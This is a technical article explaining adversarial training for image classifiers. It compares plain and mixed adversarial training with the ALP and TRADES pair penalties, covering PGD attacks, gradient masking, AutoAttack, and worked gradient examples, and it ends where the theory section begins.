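# Penalising differences between clean and adversarial predictions, compared with plain adversarial training

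## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm slightly alters each input in search of a version that the model gets wrong, and the model then learns from that altered version. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one. Some variants, of which the best known are adversarial logit pairing (2018) and TRADES (2019), add a pair penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the difference between the model's outputs on an input and on its altered copy. The papers that introduced these penalties reported gains over adversarial training without them. How much of such a gain is real depends on the baseline and on how strong the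 attacks were.

### Logits, loss and adversarial inputs

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and its decision is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how bad a prediction is, equals $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is true and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

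An attacker can use the same method as training, but hold the weights fixed and change the input to increase the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that small worst-case changes of this kind make several kinds of model give wrong answers with high confidence. The original image is called the clean input, and the altered copy is called the adversarial input.

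The alteration needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and claim success. The most common limit is on the alteration's L-infinity norm, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\varepsilon$ is usually $8/255$. Colour values run from 0 to 255 before they are rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that limits of this kind are a poor match for real attackers, but they argue that a model that fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

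### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to train models and to test them. It begins at a random point inside the permitted range around the clean input. There it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, keeps only the sign, and moves each value by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has left the permitted range goes back to the nearest edge; this is the projection. Then the procedure repeats:

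$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, $\Pi$ the projection, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. In the earlier example with a pixel value of 100, the random start might be 105 and the step size 2. If the gradient is positive twice in a row, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. If the gradient's sign then flips, the next value is 106.

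A network's robustness score depends on every part of the attack budget, which consists of $\varepsilon$, the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts from fresh random points. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$ (on the 0 to 255 scale). It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With $\varepsilon$ still at 8, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a single network tested at a fixed $\varepsilon$ scored 93.2% against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

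Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, so accuracy under them tends to be higher. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) still recommends them for ImageNet, a large photographic dataset whose classes include many dog breeds, because confusing two similar breeds means little. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) followed this advice for both training and testing, so its ImageNet figures are not comparable with those from untargeted attacks.

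Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, so can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has less access and may be able to query the model, though the definition that Kannan and colleagues adopt rules out even that. An attacker who cannot send queries can still build adversarial inputs on their own model and try them on the target, because adversarial inputs often transfer between models, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Transferred inputs are less effective, so white-box accuracy is the stronger test of a defence. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 50.0% against seven white-box steps scored 64.2% when the same attack ran on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it ran on a copy trained only on clean images.

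### Plain and mixed adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the clean images with the adversarial ones, keeps the true labels and takes a gradient step on the weights. This is plain adversarial training, which papers often label PGD-AT or Madry training.

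Such a step might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes the worst case. Danskin's theorem states that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient taken at the inner maximum gives a descent direction. Neural networks violate the theorem's conditions and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the justification is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

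The quality of the inner attack matters a good deal. When they trained against one-step attacks with a large $\varepsilon$, the network overfitted to the narrow set of inputs those attacks produce and showed no robustness to PGD. Kurakin and colleagues had already observed a related effect, which they called label leaking. Their models did better on adversarial inputs than on clean ones, because the attack uses the true label to construct its inputs and the model can learn to detect the traces this leaves.

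Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, about eight points more than its adversarially trained version. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which some loss is unavoidable. One feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a great many others are each weakly correlated with the label. Any classifier that reaches 99% clean accuracy must rely on the weak features, which an attacker can reverse with tiny changes, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. The example does not establish whether real image datasets have this structure, but the drop in clean accuracy has persisted, and *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li,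 2026) still addresses it. A comparison of two methods should therefore report both clean and robust accuracy, since one method may have gained robust accuracy only by losing clean accuracy.

One natural response is to keep some clean inputs in the training data. Kannan and colleagues reported better performance when they did not solve the min-max problem literally and instead minimised a sum of two losses:

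$$\min_{\theta} \left( \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right] \right)$$

Mixed adversarial training uses each image twice, once clean and once altered, both times with its true label. No term in the loss compares the two outputs. A model could assign "cat" a probability of 0.99 on a clean image of a cat and 0.6 on the altered version. The lower probability would increase the loss on the altered image, but there would be no added penalty for the difference between the two predictions.

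Plain and mixed adversarial training are different baselines, but the terms used in the literature obscure the difference. Kannan and colleagues call the mixed, two-term version M-PGD, yet the captions of their results tables call it "vanilla adversarial training". M-PGD trains equally on clean and adversarial inputs, so a method that improves on it would not necessarily beat a model trained only on adversarial inputs. The share of clean images can itself change robust accuracy.

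A penalty on disagreement needs a measure of how far apart two predictions are. Adversarial logit pairing uses the squared distance between logits, while TRADES uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same classes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on a clean input and 0.6 and 0.4 on its adversarial copy. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the clean prediction $P$ to the adversarial prediction $Q$ is $0.9 \log 1.5 + 0.1 \log 0.25 \approx 0.226$. In the opposite order it is about 0.311, so the order of the arguments is a design choice. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It equals cross-entropy when $P$ puts all its probability on the true label, so the KL term trains the model towards one of its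 own predictions where ordinary training would use the label.

### Upper bounds, gradient masking and AutoAttack

The true robust accuracy of a model at a given $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can check every change to 3,072 pixel values, so evaluators run an attack and count the inputs that survive. The errors in this procedure all go in one direction. If the attack finds an adversarial input, the model is certainly not robust at that point; if it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have missed it. Hence

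$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

and a stronger attack can only bring the right-hand side closer to the truth.

Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than one, provided the evaluator combines them properly. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued for taking the worst case for each image. If one attack defeats half of the test images and another defeats the other half, separate results show 50% accuracy for each attack, although no image withstands both. Even a very long run of a single attack can greatly overestimate robustness. For one MNIST network with adversarial training, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports an upper bound over 22 percentage points lower than PGD gives.

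A particular way for attacks to fail has its own name. Gradient masking occurs when the model's gradients do not point usefully towards adversarial inputs that nevertheless exist. The cross-entropy loss makes it easy to produce by accident, as Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The gradient of that loss with respect to the input is

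$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

If the model gives the right answer a probability $p_y$ close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is the whole expression. Multiplying every logit by 100 has this effect without changing any of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in roughly this condition. Their own cross-entropy attack left it at 79.67% accuracy, hardly below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. In a separate test with ordinary PGD, dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

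Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a defence may be masking gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient-based attacks do not, success rates do not rise with $\varepsilon$, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some inputs. Of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 conference, seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. They judged that plain adversarial training did not have this problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still ranks gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective until it is broken.

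Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to avoid relying on the evaluator to tune attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, starting at $2\varepsilon$ and halving it when progress stalls. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss based on a ratio of logit differences, which is unaffected by rescaling the logits, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

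Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than ten points in 13 cases. They proposed it as a minimal test, and its result is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that a high AutoAttack score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the procedure cannot distinguish between them. They also found that rankings depend on $\varepsilon$. All ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places when they varied it under the L-infinity limit.

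### Matched attack budgets

A comparison between a method with a pair penalty and one without it has a matched attack budget if the training attacks use the same $\varepsilon$, number of steps and step size, and the test attacks are equally strong against both models. If the training attacks differ, a difference in robustness may come from the stronger attack rather than the penalty.

Using the same PGD settings for both models, as many papers do, may not meet the second condition, because a step size that suits one model's loss surface may suit another's badly. Adding steps does not fix this, since the loss tends to level off after a few iterations at a fixed step size. The scale of the logits can also differ between models, which is a reasonable concern with any method that acts directly on a model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues add that default attack settings are based on experience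 with existing defences, so they may well work poorly against a new one.

Croce and Hein's results show how much the same attack can vary in strength between models. Under their cross-entropy attack on CIFAR-10, a defence by Zhang and Xu scored 71.40% and the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.75%. Under AutoAttack the order reversed, with Zhang and Xu's defence at 36.45% and the Mądry network at 44.04%. The TRADES model fell much less, from 55.28% to 53.08%, but the Mądry network lost only 0.71 points, so the lead of TRADES shrank from 10.5 points to 9.0. That drop of 1.5 points came entirely from the cross-entropy attack, run with identical settings, being weaker against TRADES than against the Mądry network. The penalty cannot be credited with all of the remaining nine points, because the two models came from different groups with different training set-ups.

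## What the pair penalty adds to the training objective

Plain and mixed adversarial training use the label as the only target. A pair penalty adds the model's output on the other copy of the same image as a second target. Similar penalties existed before they were used to defend against attacks, and TRADES is closer in form to those earlier methods than to plain adversarial training.

### Earlier penalties on output differences

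An early version dealt with accidental changes to an image. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) wanted a network's output to stay the same when software compresses, resizes or crops a picture. In one of their examples, two neighbouring video frames look identical to the human eye, but a classifier gave "fox" a score of 27% on one and 63% on the other.

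The obvious remedy was to add noisy copies to the training data, each with the original label, but this made the network worse at its main task. On an image-ranking test, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 with the strongest noise they list. They therefore kept the task loss on the clean image alone and used the noisy copy only in an extra term:

$$L_0(x) + \alpha\, D(f(x), f(x'))$$

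Here $L_0$ is the ordinary task loss, $D$ measures the distance between the two outputs, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of $D$. TRADES has the same form, but Zheng and colleagues made $x'$ by adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel, and random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, where they also tried stability training on CIFAR-10. Their stability-trained network had a clean accuracy of 94.64% and a robust accuracy of 0.15% under 20 steps of PGD.

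Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had already replaced random noise with the small input change that most alters the model's output distribution. The word "virtual" refers to the target, which is the model's current prediction instead of a label, so the method also works on unlabelled images. In a longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) wrote their method and ordinary adversarial training as the same formula with different targets.

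They aimed to reduce errors on ordinary test data. On MNIST, the test error was 1.11% with no such regularisation, 0.84% with random perturbations, 0.71% with adversarial training under a limit on Euclidean distance, and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. These figures support choosing worst-case over random perturbations, but they are error rates on clean data and provide little evidence of how the networks would perform against PGD.

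### Four objectives in one notation

Let $x$ be the clean input and $x'$ its adversarial copy, $z$ and $z'$ their logits, and $p$ and $q$ the corresponding probabilities. The label $y$ is a one-hot vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy of a prediction $q$ against a target $t$ is $\mathrm{CE}(t,q) = -\sum_i t_i \log q_i$. The losses for a single image are then:

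| Method | Loss that training minimises | Quantity that the training attack maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | $\mathrm{CE}(y,q)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(y,q)$ |
| Mixed adversarial training | $\mathrm{CE}(y,q) + \mathrm{CE}(y,p)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(y,q)$ |
| ALP | $\mathrm{CE}(y,q) + \mathrm{CE}(y,p) + \lambda \lVert z - z' \rVert^2$ | $\mathrm{CE}(y,q)$, or the score of a chosen wrong class |
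| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(y,p) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ |

ALP adds one term to mixed adversarial training, so setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the exact baseline. TRADES has no such baseline, because setting $\beta$ to zero leaves ordinary training on clean images, which gives hardly any robustness. TRADES differs from plain adversarial training in three ways: it computes the label loss on the clean input instead of the adversarial one, adds the penalty, and uses an attack that maximises a different quantity. A gap in robust accuracy between the two methods therefore does not measure the effect of the penalty alone, even if both use the same $\varepsilon$, number of steps and step size.

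The penalty weight has a large effect in TRADES. Zhang and colleagues, who write it as $1/\lambda$, trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. Under 20 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 26.53% with a weight of 0.1, 44.68% with a weight of 1 and 50.64% with a weight of 5. Clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and then to 81.72%. If the weight grew without limit, training would eventually favour a model that gives the same output for every input, because its penalty would be zero. Their main experiments use weights of 1 and 6. In the notes to the group's released code, the weight is $\beta$ and the suggested range is 1 to 10.

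Kannan and colleagues used a weight of 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, weights above 2 gave roughly the same result as mixed training. These weights are not comparable with $\beta$, because the ALP penalty is a squared distance between logits and $\beta$ multiplies a KL divergence. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) give identical probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but the squared distance between them is 27. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both give the first class a probability above 0.9999, so their KL divergence is less than 0.001, but the squared distance is 100. A model can also reduce the ALP penalty by shrinking all its logits, without making its two predictions agree any better in relative terms. Halving the logits cuts the squared distance to a quarter.

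Virtual adversarial training also fits this notation. With the KL divergence as its distance measure, its loss is $\mathrm{CE}(y,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\Vert\, q)$, where the hat means that training treats the clean prediction as a constant. Apart from the hat, this is the TRADES loss. The other differences are that Miyato and colleagues limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation, generally found it with a single gradient computation, and kept $\alpha$ at 1. Zhang and colleagues note that this and other earlier penalties lack theoretical guarantees, whereas TRADES comes with a bound on the robust error. TRADES changes the training procedure itself only modestly, by using a stronger, multi-step attack and a weight that the user can raise for more robustness.

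### What the labels leave out

Kannan and colleagues justified ALP by arguing that it uses information that training on labels does not. Suppose the training data contain a thousand pictures of cats, and an attack alters one of them. Mixed adversarial training gives both the original and the altered copy the label "cat", but the other 999 pictures have the same label, so nothing in the loss connects the altered copy to its own original. The penalty adds this connection, and they expected it to lead to better internal representations. Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, make the same criticism of plain adversarial training.

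The argument is plausible because a prediction contains more detail than a label. If the model gives a clean picture of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", the penalty trains the adversarial prediction towards all three values, including the higher probability for "dog" than for "fox", whereas the label treats both wrong classes the same.

However, an ablation in the same paper makes it doubtful that this is why logit pairing raised the measured accuracy. Kannan and colleagues also paired randomly selected clean images, most of them from different classes. Such pairs contain no useful information, yet the networks showed high robustness on MNIST and SVHN under the attacks used in the paper. Kannan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was keeping the logits small and making the model less confident. When they penalised the size of the logits directly,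 the result on MNIST was better still. Their best results with random pairs also relied on adding noise to the inputs. The experiment suggests that part of the effect came from the scale of the logits, though it does not rule out a benefit from matching an image with its own adversarial copy.

### The target of the adversarial prediction

The central difference between plain adversarial training and TRADES lies in the gradient of the loss with respect to the adversarial logits $z'$. By the definition of softmax, $\log q_i = z'_i - \log \sum_j e^{z'_j}$. Differentiating with respect to $z'_k$ gives $1 - q_k$ if $i = k$ and $-q_k$ otherwise. For any fixed target $t$ whose entries sum to one,

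$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z'_k}\left(-\sum_i t_i \log q_i\right) = q_k - t_k$$

With the label as the target, the gradient with respect to the adversarial logits is $q - y$. In the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log p_i - \sum_i p_i \log q_i$, only the second sum depends on those logits, so the gradient is $q - p$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a negative entry raises the logit for that class. Plain adversarial training therefore moves the adversarial prediction towards the label, and the gradient reaches zero only when the model gives the true class a probability of 1. TRADES moves the adversarial prediction towards the model's own clean prediction, and the gradient of the KL term is zero as soon as the two agree.

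For example, a model classifies two clean images into three classes, and class 1 is correct for both. It classifies one image correctly and the other incorrectly.

| | Clean input classified correctly | Clean input misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction $p$ | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
| Adversarial prediction $q$ | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Adversarial cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(y,q)$ | 0.916 | 1.609 |
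| Penalty $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ | 0.208 | 0.029 |
| Cross-entropy gradient $q - y$ | (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) | (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Penalty gradient $q - p$ | (−0.3, 0.3, 0) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) |

For the correctly classified image, both gradients raise the logit of class 1 and lower that of class 2. The penalty has zero gradient for class 3 because the two predictions already agree on it. With a weight of 6, the penalty gradient becomes (−1.8, 1.8, 0), which is three times as strong on class 1 as the label gradient. A larger weight does not change the target, so if the clean prediction stays fixed, the adversarial probability of class 1 still stops rising at 0.7.

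The misclassified image shows the weakness of this target. Its adversarial prediction is worse than in the other case, so the cross-entropy is higher (1.609 rather than 0.916), but the penalty is lower (0.029 rather than 0.208) because the clean prediction is wrong in nearly the same way. The penalty measures only consistency, so it would be zero if the model made exactly the same wrong prediction on both copies. In TRADES, the label corrects the predictions for such an image only through the clean cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the clean logits is $p - y = (-0.7, 0.6, 0.1)$. Correcting the clean prediction also improves the adversarial one, because both depend on the same weights and the clean prediction is the adversarial prediction's target.

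The penalty can even discourage a correct prediction, because the KL divergence grows when $q$ moves away from $p$ in any direction, including towards the true class. Suppose the attack on the misclassified image produced $q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, which is correct. The penalty would be 0.208, about seven times as large as for the wrong prediction in the table, and following its gradient of (0.3, −0.3, 0) downhill would lower the logit of the true class. Plain adversarial training never pushes that logit down, because its target is always the label.

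How much this matters depends on how many clean images the model gets wrong. Arani and colleagues used TRADES to train WideResNet models, which have a wider and larger architecture. These misclassified about 14% of clean test images on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The error rate on training images is presumably lower, but on CIFAR-100 it may well be high enough to affect the result. Later methods, including MART, change the loss for misclassified images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) writes MART's loss as a label loss on the adversarial input plus a KL penalty that has more weight when the clean prediction gives the true class a low probability.

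### The effect on the clean prediction

So far, the clean prediction has served as a fixed target. In TRADES it is also an output of the model in training, so the penalty has a gradient with respect to the clean logits too:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = p_k\left(\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)\right)$$

For the correctly classified image, this comes to (0.246, −0.225, −0.021). The first entry is positive, so the penalty lowers the clean logit of the correct class. It moves the clean and adversarial predictions towards each other, partly by making the clean one worse. The clean cross-entropy has a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which raises the correct class's logit. With a penalty weight of 1, the two gradients add up to (−0.054, −0.025, 0.079), and the update on the clean logits still narrowly favours the correct class. With a weight of 6,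 the sum is (1.175, −1.150, −0.025), and the update favours class 2, which is wrong.

This example considers only the logits of a single image, whereas real updates change weights that both copies share. With a penalty weight of 6, the gradient on the adversarial logit of class 1 is −1.8, which is larger in magnitude than the 1.175 on the clean logit, so the model as a whole may still move towards the right answer. But the example illustrates how a larger penalty weight can reduce clean accuracy, as it did in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

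*ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) splits the TRADES gradient into the same two parts, one with the clean output frozen and the other with the adversarial output frozen. Freezing the clean output throughout (stop-gradient) would make the penalty's gradient flow only through the adversarial output. Miyato and colleagues did this in virtual adversarial training by treating the current clean prediction as a constant.

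There is some evidence that the opposing gradients also occur in practice. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports that in TRADES the classification loss and the penalty push the weights of many layers in conflicting directions. The conflict disappeared in a modified TRADES that stopped the gradient through the clean prediction and used separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial inputs, which rescales each group's activations with that group's own statistics. Because both changes were made together, the comparison does not show how much stopping the gradient achieves on its own.

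Arani and colleagues object to using a single model. They argue that accuracy on clean inputs and robustness are different tasks, and that forcing one network to match its clean and adversarial outputs completely puts the two tasks in tension. They instead train a robust network on adversarial inputs and a second network on clean ones, with a KL penalty that pulls each network's predictions towards the other's. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the robust network reached 53.62% under 1,000 steps of PGD, compared with 52.12% for TRADES. With the WideResNet, it reached 50.44%, compared with 50.63% for TRADES. Its clean accuracy was higher than TRADES's in both cases, by 0.8 and 1.2 points. These results fit the idea that using one network for both tasks lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but they provide no consistent evidence that it lowers robustness.

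The balance between the two parts of the TRADES loss also shifts during training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured gradient sizes and found that the clean cross-entropy dominates in the initial epochs. This is expected because a network that has learned little gives similar outputs for an image and its altered copy, so the penalty starts small. TRADES therefore begins much like ordinary training, whereas plain adversarial training applies its entire loss to adversarial inputs from the first update.

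### The training procedure of TRADES

Zhang and colleagues write the TRADES objective with a general loss $\mathcal{L}$, for which they use cross-entropy in their multi-class experiments:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left\{\mathcal{L}(f(X), Y) + \max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)} \mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X'))/\lambda\right\}$$

The set $\mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)$ contains all the permitted copies of $X$. For each batch, the training program goes through three stages:

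1. It creates a starting point by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each clean image.
2. It runs $K$ steps of PGD from there, with the penalty in place of the label loss as the quantity to increase.
3. It computes the clean cross-entropy and the weighted penalty on the finished pair, adds them, and updates the weights.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.031$, just under 8/255, with ten steps of 0.007.

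The attack needs the noise because the penalty has its minimum at the clean input. There $q$ equals $p$, so the gradient on the logits, $q - p$, is zero, and by the chain rule so is the gradient on every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so without the noise the attack would never move. An attack on the label loss can move without noise. For a clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), when the first class is correct, the gradient on the logits at the clean input is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

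A standard deviation of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale, but it is enough to give the penalty a tiny gradient, which the sign operation turns into a full-sized step. The random start in the PGD of Mądry and colleagues is much larger, since it can land anywhere in the permitted range.

Miyato and colleagues had met the same problem in virtual adversarial training. Because the divergence has a zero gradient at the clean input, they approximated it for a small change $r$ by $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The output is then most sensitive along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. To find this direction, they took a very small random step, computed the gradient there, rescaled it and used it as the next direction. Repeating this brings the direction closer to the eigenvector, but they found one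 round was enough. The first step of the TRADES attack uses the same second-order information, because a gradient computed very close to the clean input is approximately $H$ times the noise. The later steps start further away, where the gradient no longer vanishes.

The attack maximises the divergence because the training objective contains that maximum. The clean cross-entropy does not depend on $X'$, so the permitted copy with the largest penalty also gives the largest total loss. The error bound behind TRADES also involves this maximum. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes TRADES as generating data with the maximum difference in predicted distribution "instead of generating the most adversarial data". When the clean prediction is confident and correct, the two criteria are almost the same, because $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ approaches $\mathrm{CE}(y,q)$ as $p$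 approaches the label. They can differ considerably when the clean prediction is uncertain or wrong.

ALP's attack does not try to maximise the penalty. It uses labels, either to increase the loss on the true class or, as in the ImageNet experiments of Kannan and colleagues, to move the image towards a chosen wrong class. ALP then penalises the distance between the logits of the clean image and those of the attacked image, though other permitted copies may have logits much further from the clean ones. TRADES also penalises a difference between outputs, but its attack tries to find the largest difference so that training can reduce it.

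### Cross-entropy or KL divergence

The TRADES paper and its released code use slightly different penalties. With cross-entropy as the loss, the penalty in the paper is $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, while the code computes the KL divergence. The KL form also appears in a user's port of the attack loop, posted in the forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, and in *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks. In describing stability training, Zheng and colleagues similarly name the KL divergence but write out the cross-entropy.

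The two are related by

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) + H(p)$$

where $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ is the entropy of the clean prediction, which is high when the model is unsure. For the correctly classified image in the example, the values are 1.010 = 0.208 + 0.802. The entropy does not depend on the adversarial input, so both forms lead to the same attack and the same gradient on the adversarial logits. If training stopped the gradient through the clean prediction, the choice would make no difference at all.

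However, TRADES does not stop that gradient, and minimising the entropy rewards confident clean predictions. In the example, the gradient on the clean logits is (−0.066, −0.063, 0.129) for the cross-entropy form and (0.246, −0.225, −0.021) for the KL form. The first entry, for the correct class, differs in sign, so the cross-entropy form slightly raises that logit and the KL form lowers it. With a weight of 6, the difference is substantial, and an implementation that follows the paper's formula is not equivalent to one that follows the code. Later work tends to follow the code. For example, *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the TRADES penalty as the KL divergence between the clean and adversarial output distributions.

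### Computing cost and unlabelled inputs

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, which needs a forward and a backward pass through the network at every step. TRADES also needs the clean prediction for comparison, which *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) counts as one extra forward pass. The weight update also takes slightly more computation, because it uses both the clean and the adversarial input, whereas plain adversarial training uses only the adversarial input.

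If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, an update with a ten-step attack takes roughly as long as 33 forward passes for plain adversarial training, 36 for mixed training or ALP, and 37 for TRADES. TRADES therefore takes about 12% longer than plain adversarial training. This estimate agrees with the remark by Zhang and colleagues that TRADES needs the same computational resources as the earlier mixed training of Kurakin and colleagues.

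A careless implementation needs more computation. The port in the forum thread recomputes the clean prediction at every attack step, although neither the clean image nor the weights have changed. This raises the estimate to 46 units, 39% above plain training. Torchattacks computes the clean prediction once and stores it. Two groups that report "TRADES with ten steps" may therefore have used noticeably different amounts of computing time on the same procedure.

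Neither the TRADES attack nor the penalty requires labels, because both depend only on the two predictions. The attack function in Torchattacks accepts labels but never uses them. Only the clean cross-entropy requires them, so Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images can contribute to the penalty, as they had in virtual adversarial training. The cross-entropy terms in plain adversarial training and ALP cannot use such images unless someone labels them first.

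## Theory: error bounds for the pair penalty

Zhang and colleagues derived the TRADES loss from an upper bound on robust error, which they proved for binary classifiers. The TRADES algorithm does not follow this bound closely, and plain adversarial training has a comparable one, so the bound is not a reason to prefer TRADES. Later theorists have found gaps in the case for both methods.

### Natural error and boundary error

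With two classes, the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the model gives each input $X$ a single score $f(X)$ whose sign is the predicted label. Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus true robust accuracy.

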